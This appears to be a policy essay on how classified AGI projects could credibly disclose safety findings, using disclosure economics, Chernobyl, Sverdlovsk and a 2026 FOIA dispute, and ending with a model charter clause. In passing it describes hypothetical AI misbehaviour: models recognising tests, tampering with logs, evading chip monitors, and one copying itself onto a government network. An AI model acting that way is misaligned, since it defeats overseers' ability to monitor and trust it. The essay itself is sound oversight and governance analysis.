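Rivals and citizens who read a safety finding see only what the project chose to release. Economists have studied this situation since the early 1980s, mostly in the case of sellers and company managers. They found that a buyer can often infer a fault from a seller's silence, but only if the buyer knows the seller was free to speak. A classified project often isn't free to speak, so its silence could mean that it has bad news or that the law forbids it to share good news.

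### When silence means bad news

Grossman (1981), in *The Informational Role of Warranties and Private Disclosure about Product Quality*, imagines a seller of closed boxes that each hold up to 100 apples. The seller can't lie about the number, because buyers can count the apples later, but he can say as little as he likes. If he says "at least six", buyers conclude that there are exactly six, since a seller with seven would have said "at least seven" and charged more. If he says nothing, they assume the box is empty. A seller with any apples therefore does best by giving the true number.

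The same reasoning could apply to an AGI project. Suppose everyone knows that the project has measured how often its monitor misses deceptive answers, and that it is allowed to publish the result. A project with a miss rate of 1% would publish it. Outsiders would then expect a project that does not publish to have a higher rate, so a project with 5% would publish too. This process, which economists call unravelling, would continue until only the worst projects had nothing to gain by publishing.

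Milgrom's *Good News and Bad News* (1981) reaches a similar result for a salesman who can conceal data but can't misreport it. If communication costs nothing and the buyer can detect any withholding, the buyer assumes the worst about whatever is missing, so the salesman discloses everything. In another version of the model, the salesman reports his most favourable data and withholds the rest.

Both results require statements that someone can check. Grossman's example of a statement nobody can check is a doctor's claim to be the best ulcer doctor in the world. Nobody can check a project's claim to have the world's best alignment methods either. But an inspector could check a claim like "The monitor missed 12 of 400 deceptive answers" against the test records.

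### How secrecy provides cover

Dye (1985), in *Disclosure of Nonproprietary Information*, asked why managers often withhold information such as earnings forecasts, whose release would change the share price but not the company's future earnings. In his model, investors can't tell whether a silent manager has any information to disclose. *Disclosure Games with Large Evidence Spaces* (2019) notes that unravelling also fails in later models when the sender may have no evidence and can't prove that it has none.

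Bertomeu, Cheynel and Hu (2026), in *Random Disclosure Costs*, treat Dye's case as one where the cost of disclosure is either zero or infinite, and outsiders can't see which. Secrecy law can have the same effect, because a project barred from publishing a result faces an infinite cost, and outsiders may not know whether the ban applies.

Suppose a project's safety is equally likely to rate anywhere from 0 to 1, and the law bars the project from speaking half the time. A project that is free to speak will do so only if its safety rates higher than outsiders would assume from silence, which is about 0.41.

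We can check this with 100 such projects. The law bars 50 of them from publishing, and their average quality is 0.5. Of the other 50, about 21 fall below the cutoff of 0.41 and choose not to publish, with an average quality of about 0.21. The average for all 71 silent projects is then about 0.41, which matches the cutoff. A project with a quality of 0.3 therefore looks better if it stays silent than if it publishes, and the reverse is true at 0.5.

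If *q* is the chance that the law bars a project from speaking, the cutoff is √*q* ÷ (1 + √*q*), and the share of projects that stay silent is √*q*.

| How often the law bars disclosure | Quality below which everything stays hidden | Projects that are silent | Silent projects that chose to be |
|---|---|---|---|
| Half the time | 0.41 | 71% | 29% |
| One time in ten | 0.24 | 32% | 68% |
| One time in a hundred | 0.09 | 10% | 90% |
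| Never | 0 | 0% | None |

When a ban applies to a tenth of projects, almost a third of all projects stay silent, because those with bad news can pretend the ban covers them. Narrowing the ban therefore frees the projects it used to cover and also takes away an excuse from the others. If a public rule said that projects may always state whether a model passed its escape tests, a project that refused to do so could no longer blame the ban.

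Publishing may also shrink a project's lead, which is a cost of disclosure. Under Bertomeu and colleagues' equation, a project with a fixed disclosure cost of 0.1 would withhold everything below 0.2, even if the law never barred disclosure. If the law bars disclosure one time in ten, adding that cost raises the cutoff from 0.24 to about 0.35. When they fitted their model to company earnings forecasts, they found that managers disclose a good deal of bad news, which they explain by disclosure costs that vary and that investors can't observe. So publishing a failure doesn't show that a project publishes its worst ones.

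All these models assume that readers know how often the law requires silence and reason correctly about it. Real readers may not notice that anything is missing, which makes it easier to hide information.

### Publishing the best of many results

A project can also mislead readers with true results. Suppose an unsafe system has a 5% chance of passing each test. If the project runs 20 independent tests, the chance of at least one pass is 1 − 0.95<sup>20</sup>, or about 64%. The project can then publish the pass and withhold the failures.

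Suppose a project runs 20 safety tests and publishes only one result, a pass. How much that pass is worth as evidence depends on what readers know about the other 19 tests. Say readers start with an even chance that the system is safe, and that a safe system passes each test 90% of the time and an unsafe one 5% of the time. If they believe the project ran only one test, the pass raises the chance that the system is safe to about 95%. If they know it ran 20 and would have published any pass, the chance rises only to about 61%. If they learn that the other 19 were failures, they can be almost certain that the system is unsafe.

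Repeating the same test on the same model would often give the same answer, so 20 tests may amount to far fewer independent ones. Staff could make the tests more independent by changing the questions, the instructions or the version of the model.

Drug research provides a well-documented case. In a 2008 paper in the *New England Journal of Medicine*, Erick Turner and colleagues compared the published trials of 12 antidepressants with the complete set held by American regulators. The regulators had judged 38 of the 74 trials (51%) positive. In the journals, 48 of 51 trials (94%) appeared positive, because most of the unfavourable trials were never published and 11 were published in a form that made them look favourable. Turner's team could measure the gap only because the regulators, as well as the companies, had the full list.

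AI companies have had similar opportunities. *The Leaderboard Illusion* (Singh et al., 2025) examined Chatbot Arena, a website that ranks models by users' votes. The site let some companies privately test several unreleased versions before choosing which to list, and Meta tested 27 before releasing Llama 4. The site's operators disputed parts of the analysis. Private testing can be a sensible way to choose a product, but readers who see only the chosen version's score will probably overestimate how good that version is.

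### Chernobyl: a detailed account with a gap

A reactor at the Chernobyl nuclear power station exploded on 26 April 1986. The Soviet government announced the accident two days later, after Swedish instruments had detected the fallout. That August, a Soviet delegation presented a long report at a five-day meeting of the International Atomic Energy Agency in Vienna. Many of the foreign experts there had expected evasion, and they praised the delegation's openness.

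The agency's safety advisers soon published a summary, INSAG-1, based on what the delegation had told them. It put most of the blame on the operators for breaking rules and disabling safety systems. The delegation had admitted one serious design fault, that the reactor gained power when its cooling water turned to steam, but had not explained how dangerous the control rods were.

Control rods slow a reactor down by absorbing neutrons. In this design, a graphite section hung below each rod. When operators pulled a rod all the way out, the graphite sat in the middle of the core with water underneath. Pushing the rod back in first replaced that water with graphite, which absorbs far fewer neutrons, so an emergency shutdown could briefly raise power at the bottom of the core. Soviet specialists saw this in 1983 while starting up a reactor in Lithuania. The chief designer told the power stations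 that he would restrict how far operators could withdraw the rods, but no restriction followed before the accident.

The advisers revised their account in 1992, in INSAG-7, after Soviet investigators had re-examined the accident. They gave the reactor's design much more weight as a cause and withdrew several charges against the operators. For example, INSAG-1 had treated running the reactor below 700 megawatts as a violation, but INSAG-7 found that no rule had forbidden it and that the claim came from oral statements by Soviet experts. The advisers still criticised the operators for putting the reactor into a dangerous state.

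The Vienna report contained plenty of bad news, mostly about the staff of one power station. It left out bad news about the designers and more than a dozen other reactors of the same type. The remedies the delegation announced gave a clue to the omission, since one was to stop operators from withdrawing the control rods completely. A reader of an AGI project's incident report could likewise ask what fault each remedy would fix, and whether the report describes that fault.

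### Sverdlovsk: a false account

In April 1979, anthrax killed at least 66 people in the Soviet city of Sverdlovsk, now Yekaterinburg. Officials blamed contaminated meat. American intelligence agencies suspected a leak from a military laboratory there, which would have been evidence of a banned biological weapons programme.

In 1988, Soviet doctors visited the United States and presented evidence for the meat explanation. Matthew Meselson, a Harvard biologist who had studied the question for years, found it plausible, as did many others in the audience. They were experts, but the Soviets had selected the evidence they were judging.

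The explanation was discredited after Soviet rule ended. President Boris Yeltsin said in 1992 that the military had caused the outbreak, and Meselson's team went to the city to investigate. The KGB had taken the hospital records, but two local pathologists, Faina Abramova and Lev Grinberg, had kept tissue samples and notes. The samples and notes showed chest damage typical of inhaling anthrax rather than eating it.

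Meselson's team then used interviews and an official list of victims to map where people had been in early April. Most had lived or worked in a narrow strip about 4 kilometres long, running south from the military laboratory. Animals had died further along the same line, up to about 50 kilometres away. Weather records showed the wind had blown in that direction on 2 April. The team published its findings in *Science* in 1994.

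The false account failed because it had to fit evidence that its authors did not fully control, such as the wind and the victims' addresses. The gap in the Chernobyl account was harder for outsiders to find because the useful evidence was in Soviet design offices. Many AGI incidents would be more like Chernobyl. If a model deceived its testers without reaching an outside network, every record of the deception could be on the project's own computers.

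### What each remedy can prove

If a project wants outsiders to believe its disclosures, it can give up some control over the evidence in advance. The table lists five ways to do this.

| Remedy | What it can show | What a dishonest project could still do |
|---|---|---|
| Registering tests in advance | The project did not drop a planned test or move the pass mark | Try the test informally first and register it only if the result looks good |
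| Publishing the number of withheld results | How much is missing | Withhold the most important result |
| Sealing records and opening them later | The record existed on a certain date and nobody has changed it since | Seal a false record |
| Repeating the work on public models | The method or fault exists outside the project | Exaggerate what it means for the secret model |
| Giving inspectors access | The account matches what the inspectors saw | Keep some systems or records out of sight |

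Registration works best if someone outside the project holds the register, as the drug regulators did. If the subject of a test is secret, the project could publish only a cryptographic hash of the test plan, computed with a stronger algorithm than the early versions of SHA. When the project later releases the plan, anyone can compute its hash and check that it matches the published one.

Readers can work out the range of possible pass rates if they know how many results a project withheld. If a project registers 20 tests, publishes 14 passes and withholds six results, the pass rate is between 70% and 100%. If it adds that exactly two of the withheld tests were failures, readers know that the rate is 90%, without learning which tests the system failed.

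Sealed records also use fingerprints. The project should add random text to each record before computing its fingerprint, so that outsiders can't compute the fingerprints of "pass" and "fail" and see which matches. It should also publish the number of sealed records and promise to open all of them. Otherwise, it could seal two contradictory accounts of an accident and open whichever later suited it.

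Outside researchers can test findings about general methods and faults on public models, without access to the project. If the project reports that models given impossible tasks tamper with their logs, university researchers can give such tasks to models they already have. Reproducing the tampering would make the warning credible, but failing to reproduce it might mean only that the public models are too weak. Outside researchers largely cleared the DES tables of suspicion, but they could not show whether anyone held the key to Dual_EC_DRBG's back door.

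Inspectors can check claims about the secret model itself. For instance, the outside investigators of the Hugging Face break-in disagreed with OpenAI about the agents' motive after reading the underlying records. *Frontier AI Auditing* (Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues, 2026) proposes levels of assurance for such inspections, from a short audit of particular systems to continuous checks that should work even if the developer tries to deceive the auditors. A rival state would probably want close to the highest level before relying on a classified project's claims.

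Inspectors also need a way to find what a project hasn't disclosed. *Verifying International Agreements on AI* (Baker, Kulp and colleagues, 2025) describes six largely independent approaches, including security features built into chips, monitoring devices attached to them and protection for whistleblowers. It adds that engineers have yet to build or thoroughly test many of these technologies.

One such check compares a project's available computing power with the amount its declared work used. With 100,000 chips running for 90 days, a project has 9 million chip-days. If its declared work accounts for 8.1 million, inspectors should ask about the other 900,000, which could be a hidden training run. The check is much weaker against hidden safety tests, because a test with damaging results might use less than a thousandth of that. Inspectors are more likely to find such a test through the register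 or a member of staff who speaks up.

Even an inspector's own test can mislead if the model recognises it as a test. Needham and colleagues (2025), in *Large Language Models Often Know When They Are Being Evaluated*, asked models to tell records of tests from records of ordinary use. Given one of each, the best of these models, all now old, would have picked out the test about 83% of the time, compared with 92% for people. Inspectors should therefore compare test results with records of how the model behaves in the project's daily work.

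### The withheld testing framework

A current American dispute shows how much a list of withheld records can tell outsiders. The White House had finished a voluntary framework for reviewing AI models before their release by 1 August 2026, under the same June order that created the classified benchmark. Axios' *White House finalizes AI framework behind closed doors* (2026) notes that the order makes the benchmark and its threshold secret, but not the framework. Semafor's *White House’s AI framework close-hold fuels industry concerns* reports that officials nevertheless told a handful of companies that they would not publish it. TechRadar's *Federal agencies sued amid allegations Trump admin could be using AI framework* reports that a White House spokesperson said officials would not "broadcast" things to everyone just because they were unclassified.

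The nonprofit Protect Democracy asked for the records in August and sued four agencies on 1 September. Its *Uncovering the Trump administration’s secret rules for AI model release* (2026) argues that the executive branch is choosing, without outside oversight, which models companies can release. The government soon handed over 132 pages, but *Secret US AI evaluation framework has been partly revealed* (Marcus, 2026) says they revealed the framework only "very partly". The two sides then narrowed the request to four subjects: the framework's text, the trusted partners who get early access to models, the legal authority for the reviews, and the terms for joining a clearinghouse called GOLD EAGLE.

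On 30 October, the government refused to release anything more. It had found 30 records totalling 60 pages and withheld every page, citing national security, a 2015 law on sharing cybersecurity information, commercial confidentiality, and the privacy of legal advice and internal deliberation. These details come from *White House Withholds All 30 Records on Its AI Pre-Release Review Framework* (2026), a summary by Bot Mutiny, a small site, of a letter that Protect Democracy posted.

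Protect Democracy's *Combined FOIA Requests* (2026) asked for an index explaining each refusal, which US courts have expected from agencies since *Vaughn v. Rosen* in 1973. The index lists the framework, which is seven pages long and dated 31 July, and a draft executive order from May. The other 28 records are emails and a letter telling AI laboratories which trusted partners had clearance for early access. Bot Mutiny found no entry for the GOLD EAGLE terms, so either the document doesn't exist, the search missed it, or the index lists it under another description.

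The government says it derived the list of partners from companies' confidential customer lists, which would be an ordinary commercial reason to withhold the names. The case for hiding all seven pages of the framework is weaker, because rules about confidentiality and insider risk would not obviously help an attacker. The framework could also contain the secret threshold, but officials could black that out, although they say no part of the records can reasonably be separated and released.

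The national security claim also raises the question of when officials classified the framework, since that exemption covers only classified information. They may have classified it from the start, or only after Protect Democracy asked for it. The 2009 order on classification allows officials to classify a document after someone requests it, but requires a senior official to direct the decision for each document. A judge can settle such questions by reading the records privately. Bot Mutiny had found no ruling on them by 6 November.

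The reviews are close to Dye's case. CBS News' *White House framework for testing AI models remains hidden* reports that neither the government nor the companies have to publish results or say who took part. OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, chose to disclose that the company had submitted its Astra model, and he called the process "productive". Outsiders can't tell whether a company that says nothing declined to take part, has no model above the threshold, or had a bad review.

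In the AI Now Institute's *The New Secret White House AI Rulebook*, the institute's Aya Ibrahim objects that the public can't judge whether the benchmarks are any good. Homeland Security News Wire's commentary *The White House’s Secret AI Testing Framework Threatens Trust and Innovation* accepts that officials should hide details that could help someone carry out a cyberattack, but says there is no reason to hide the definition of a covered model or the criteria for judging one. Even if officials kept the criteria secret to stop developers from training models to meet them, every six months they could publish how many models they had reviewed and how many developers had changed or delayed a release as a result.

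## Writing publication duties into a project's charter

Protect Democracy could sue over the White House's testing framework because a freedom of information law gave it the right to request government records. That right would get outsiders very little from a classified AGI project, since courts usually defer to the government's judgement about what is secret. A stronger duty to publish would have to be in the project's charter, the statute or treaty that creates it. Few published proposals for such projects include such a duty.

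### National projects

Hastings-Woodhouse wants Congress to create a civilian board of technical experts that could block the project's riskiest steps. Technical teams would have to present a safety case before a large training run and again before staff used the new model. The project could go ahead only if a supermajority of the board approved. But her proposal doesn't require anyone to publish the safety cases or the research behind them.

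She points out that existing law might force some disclosure. If the project were a defence contract, it could be overseen by the Defense Department's inspector general, who reports to Congress twice a year. The department must publish those reports within 60 days, except for material that could threaten national security. A problem from the start of a reporting period could therefore be eight months old before the public read about it, and the exception could cover most of the technical detail.

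Two of her other proposals would let more information out. She would place work on verifying treaties outside the secret core of the project so that foreign partners could join. If a catastrophic risk forced a long pause, she thinks the United States should tell China about it and ideally provide evidence of the capabilities that caused it. However, she limits the board to technical safety and leaves diplomacy to other officials, so the experts who ordered the pause would have no power to tell China why.

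*America's Superintelligence Project* (Harris and Harris, 2025), written for the consultancy Gladstone AI, draws on interviews with more than 100 specialists. Harris and Harris want the United States to "commit to as much transparency and oversight as we can", partly to win the trust of allies. The public version, which has long passages blacked out, appears to contain no specific duty to release safety findings. The oversight they describe is mostly internal, such as overseers who talk directly to researchers. They are more definite about sharing the economic benefits, and want an "offramp" that would bring the project's capabilities to the market.

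They are cautious because technical secrets spread easily. Researchers at leading laboratories told them that a single insight could make training ten times more efficient, and that one expert could explain it to another in ten minutes. They even list freedom of information requests among the ways security-critical details might leak.

Yet Harris and Harris also want the government to declassify intelligence about threats quickly, so that AI laboratories can defend themselves. The same reasoning supports a duty to warn laboratories that a widely used monitor fails. In both cases, the government knows about a danger that laboratories can't guard against until they hear of it.

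### International projects

*Multinational AGI Consortium (MAGIC)* (Hausenloy, Miotti and Dennis, 2023) proposes an international laboratory that would be the only place allowed to develop advanced AI. Member states would share the benefits, such as medical discoveries. The laboratory's scientists would face prison for revealing its secrets, and it would vet research before sharing it with outside researchers, including those from member states. A related proposal, *Taking control* (2023), adds security clearances and an isolated network, but also promises the world democratic oversight.

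The vetting is meant to prevent capability spillover. MAGIC might find a way to get the same performance from a smaller "black box", a model whose workings nobody understands. That would make its own systems safer, but anyone who applied the technique to the largest existing models could make them much more powerful. This is a good reason to check research before release, but Hausenloy and colleagues don't name a reviewer, set a deadline or offer an appeal.

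The MAGIC proposal also suggests that many countries could join the ban on outside development while only a few took part in the most advanced research. A country could then give up its own AGI work without gaining any right to see the evidence that MAGIC's work was safe. The bargain would be fairer if the charter required MAGIC to give every member its safety cases, even if it withheld its methods.

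In *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence*, Scher, Abecassis and colleagues propose a coalition, led by the United States and China, that would stop development instead of sharing it. The agreement would ban both training runs above 10<sup>24</sup> operations and research that brings superintelligence closer or makes the agreement harder to verify.

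A duty to publish could conflict with the second ban. Suppose a laboratory discovers how to hide a training run from the devices that monitor AI chips. Publishing the method would help cheats, but keeping it secret would leave every government relying on devices that can be evaded. The agreement would need a confidential way to report such a finding to all the governments at once.

The AI Futures Project's *AI 2040 Transparency Plan* (July 2026) comes closest to a full duty to publish. It would withhold the models' weights and internal activity, and some of the training data and settings. Anyone could request almost anything else from the research data centres, including code and records of the models' reasoning.

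The data centres would send out only about one megabyte a second in total, and requesters would bid for a share of it, with no reviewer checking each request. A model with a trillion weights, at two bytes each, takes up two million megabytes. A thief who captured the whole connection would need about 23 days to copy it, and the copy would also appear in a public database. The limit would not protect a training method that fits on one page, but the plan's supporters accept that most methods would become public.

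The same document describes filtered transparency, an alternative that is more like a classified project. Researchers would work inside a security boundary, and the public might see redacted versions of reports that both the United States and China had approved. The AI Futures Project's "very rough" guess is that 47% of algorithmic progress would leak to outsiders under this arrangement, mostly through researchers who come and go. It puts the leak at 67% under near-total openness, and at 14% if researchers could neither leave nor communicate. The group admits that it lacks security expertise, but if its guesses are about right, filtering would protect only a fifth more of the progress than near-total openness would, and outsiders could no longer check safety cases properly.

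American and Chinese regulators could also ban dangerous lines of research under the plan. One criticism is that a small elite would decide what scientists may study. *Our response to Séb Krier on Plan A* replies that the evidence for each ban would be public, so anyone could check the regulators' work. That reply depends on near-total openness, because under filtered transparency outsiders would have only the redacted reports.

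### CERN and the Atomic Energy Act

In 1953, twelve European countries signed the convention that created CERN, the particle physics laboratory near Geneva. Under Article II, CERN has "no concern with work for military requirements", and its results "shall be published or otherwise made generally available". The article includes no exception for secrets and no deadline for publication.

CERN has published its results ever since, mainly because the same clause excludes military work, which left governments little reason to classify anything. Particle physics also had few immediate uses in weapons or industry, and the staff already wanted to publish because physicists build their careers on publications.

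A classified AGI project could not adopt the first half of the clause, because its systems would have military uses from the start. Supporters of a "CERN for AI" therefore have to decide which parts of CERN they want to copy. Hausenloy and colleagues cite CERN as a precedent for concentrating equipment in one place, but they propose secrecy where CERN requires publication. A separate laboratory that tested only publicly available models could probably use the CERN clause almost unchanged.

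The US Atomic Energy Act of 1946 also began with openness. Senator Brien McMahon's original bill, from December 1945, had a section called "Dissemination of Information", which would have let people share basic science freely. Two months later, the public learned of a Soviet spy ring in Canada that had obtained atomic information. Senators then rewrote the section and renamed it "Control of Information".

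Under the final Act, the spread of scientific and technical information was still to be "permitted and encouraged", but only where this was consistent with control. Restricted Data stayed secret until the new Atomic Energy Commission decided that publication was safe, and the Act set no deadline for that decision. It allowed the death penalty for revealing such data in order to injure the United States, but set no penalty for officials who withheld harmless data.

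The commission declassified a good deal of basic science, so the promise had some effect. But an official unsure whether to release a document had to weigh a general hope of openness against a criminal law, so secrecy was the safer choice.

The table compares the two laws with the proposals. It leaves out Scher and colleagues' proposed agreement, which mainly restricts research.

| Text | What the project must release | To whom | Who decides | What it may withhold | What happens on breach |
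|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hastings-Woodhouse | Inspector general's reports, under existing law | Congress, then the public | The Defense Department | Anything that could threaten national security | Silent |
| Harris and Harris | Apparently nothing specific | The public, in a general pledge | Apparently silent | Apparently no stated limit | Apparently silent |
| Hausenloy and colleagues | Benefits, but no safety findings | Member states | Silent | Any research that fails vetting | Prison for leaks; silent on withholding |
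| *AI 2040 Transparency Plan* | Nearly all code, experiments and records | Anyone | Whoever makes a request | Weights, internal activity, some data and settings | Auditors and public logs help to expose it |
| CERN Convention | All results | Everyone | CERN | No exception | Members can take a dispute to the International Court of Justice |
| Atomic Energy Act of 1946 | Whatever the commission judges safe | The public | The commission | All other Restricted Data | Up to death for leaks; nothing for withholding |

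Where a text sets penalties, they are for disclosing too much. A charter meant to favour openness would also have to penalise withholding.

### Several governments, several secrecy laws

Each member of a consortium would have its own secrecy laws, and a later law in one country can override what its leaders promised the others. In 1944, President Roosevelt and Prime Minister Churchill secretly agreed that their countries would continue full collaboration on atomic energy after the war. Most members of Congress didn't know about the agreement when they passed the Atomic Energy Act of 1946, which cut Britain off from much of the work its own scientists had contributed to. Britain then built its own bomb and tested it in 1952.

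A consortium could avoid some of this with a single classification guide. Each member would pass a law that applied only that guide to information created in the project. If the United States created a category like Restricted Data for AGI, the law creating it would need to exempt the consortium. Otherwise, an American scientist's ideas could become American secrets as soon as she had them, wherever she worked.

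Countries would still want control over the secrets they brought. Suppose ten countries belong to the consortium, and each would independently object to one finding in ten. If all ten had to agree, about 35% of findings would be released. If only countries that had contributed secret information could object, and three had contributed to a typical finding, about 73% would be released. The charter should therefore limit each country's objection to the passages that contain its own information.

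Voting rules can also give one member a veto. The research group Forethought has suggested Intelsat, an international satellite consortium founded in 1964, as a model for an AGI project. Votes in Intelsat depended on investment, and the American member began with 61%. Important decisions needed at least 12.5 percentage points more of the vote than the largest member held, so the American member could block them but could not make them alone.

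Under the same rule, an AGI consortium's largest funder could block any publication it disliked. The charter could instead require the release of every finding unless two-thirds of the votes opposed it. A member with 61% of the votes would then need at least one ally to keep a finding secret. Filtered transparency makes the veto problem worse, because the United States and China would each have to approve every report and either could remove evidence of its own failures.

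The hardest problem is that a government can suspend its own duty to publish. A charter cannot stop a legislature from repealing a law or a state from leaving a treaty, but it can make sure that outsiders know when this happens. The International Covenant on Civil and Political Rights, for example, lets governments suspend some rights in an emergency and requires them to tell the other parties at once which rights and why. The instruction that stopped the American testing centre from publishing in June 2026 had no public text and no end date. Under a similar rule for safety findings, officials would have had to announce the instruction.

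### A model clause

Partial disclosure needs more careful drafting than full openness, because outsiders who could see everything could object to conduct that broke the spirit of a vague rule. In Planned Obsolescence's *Total research transparency would be nice*, the METR evaluator recalls a friend saying that having to justify each question in advance is like checking a building's security without seeing the blueprints, by asking the owner if they know of any unlocked doors.

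The clause below therefore covers every safety finding, including ones nobody has asked about, and requires anyone who wants a finding kept secret to give a reason. It assumes a release authority with several members and a board like the one Hastings-Woodhouse proposes. The time limits are suggestions.

> 1. The project shall enter every safety finding in a register held by an outside inspector, within 14 days of the test or incident that produced it.
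> 2. The project shall publish each finding within 90 days of its entry. The release authority may withhold a passage only if it explains in writing why publishing it would do more harm than good.
> 3. If the authority withholds a passage, the project shall publish the lesson in general terms.
> 4. The project shall publish the cause of every incident, including mistakes by staff, leaders or member governments.
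> 5. A decision to withhold lapses after one year unless the authority renews it in writing.
> 6. A member government may suspend publication of a finding once, for up to 60 days, by public notice.
> 7. The board shall not approve a larger training run while any finding is overdue.

The last paragraph adds a penalty, which the other texts lack. Leaders racing a rival may not care much about a fine, but they will care about this penalty because it affects their next training run.

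### Three cases

The first case is a harmless evaluation result, such as the finding that sycophancy gets worse as models grow. Publishing any passage of it would not do more harm than good, so the project has to publish the finding within 104 days of the test. But paragraph 6 lets each government suspend publication for 60 days, so ten governments taking turns could delay it by 600 days. The members should share a single suspension per finding.

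Suppose the project finds a training method that stops models from trying to escape and halves the computing power they need. The release authority has to compare the benefit of releasing it with the lead the project would lose, as in the earlier break-even example. If the authority withholds the method, paragraph 3 still requires a general lesson. That works for many findings, but not for one like training from human feedback, where the lesson reveals the method. The authority needs a power to withhold the lesson too, though it should be harder to use than the ordinary power to withhold a passage.

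Under paragraph 5, the method would come up for review again after a year. The decision about publishing it could change if outsiders had discovered it by then, or if the project had learned that rivals were having trouble controlling their own models.

In the third case, a model copies itself onto a member government's network because the project's director ignored a warning. The authority could withhold the route the model took but not the ignored warning, because paragraph 4 requires the project to publish its leaders' mistakes. The embarrassed government could use the members' one suspension, but the public notice of that suspension would give people a reason to ask questions.

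The director could most easily avoid the charter's requirements by keeping the incident off the register, perhaps by calling it a network fault. To catch this, the inspector would need the project's test logs and direct contact with its staff. Paragraph 7 could increase the temptation to look for fewer problems, because the project would then have fewer findings to publish and fewer reasons to stop training. The board should therefore also refuse a larger training run if the project has skipped any of the tests required at that stage.

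With these changes, three paragraphs would read:

> 3. If the authority withholds a passage, the project shall publish the lesson in general terms, unless two-thirds of the authority's members conclude that the lesson would reveal the method. If they do, the project shall publish only the finding's number and the date it was entered in the register.
> 6. The member governments may suspend a finding's publication once between them, for up to 60 days, by a public notice naming the government that asked for the suspension and the date it ends.
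> 7. The board shall not approve a larger training run while any finding is overdue or any required safety test is incomplete.
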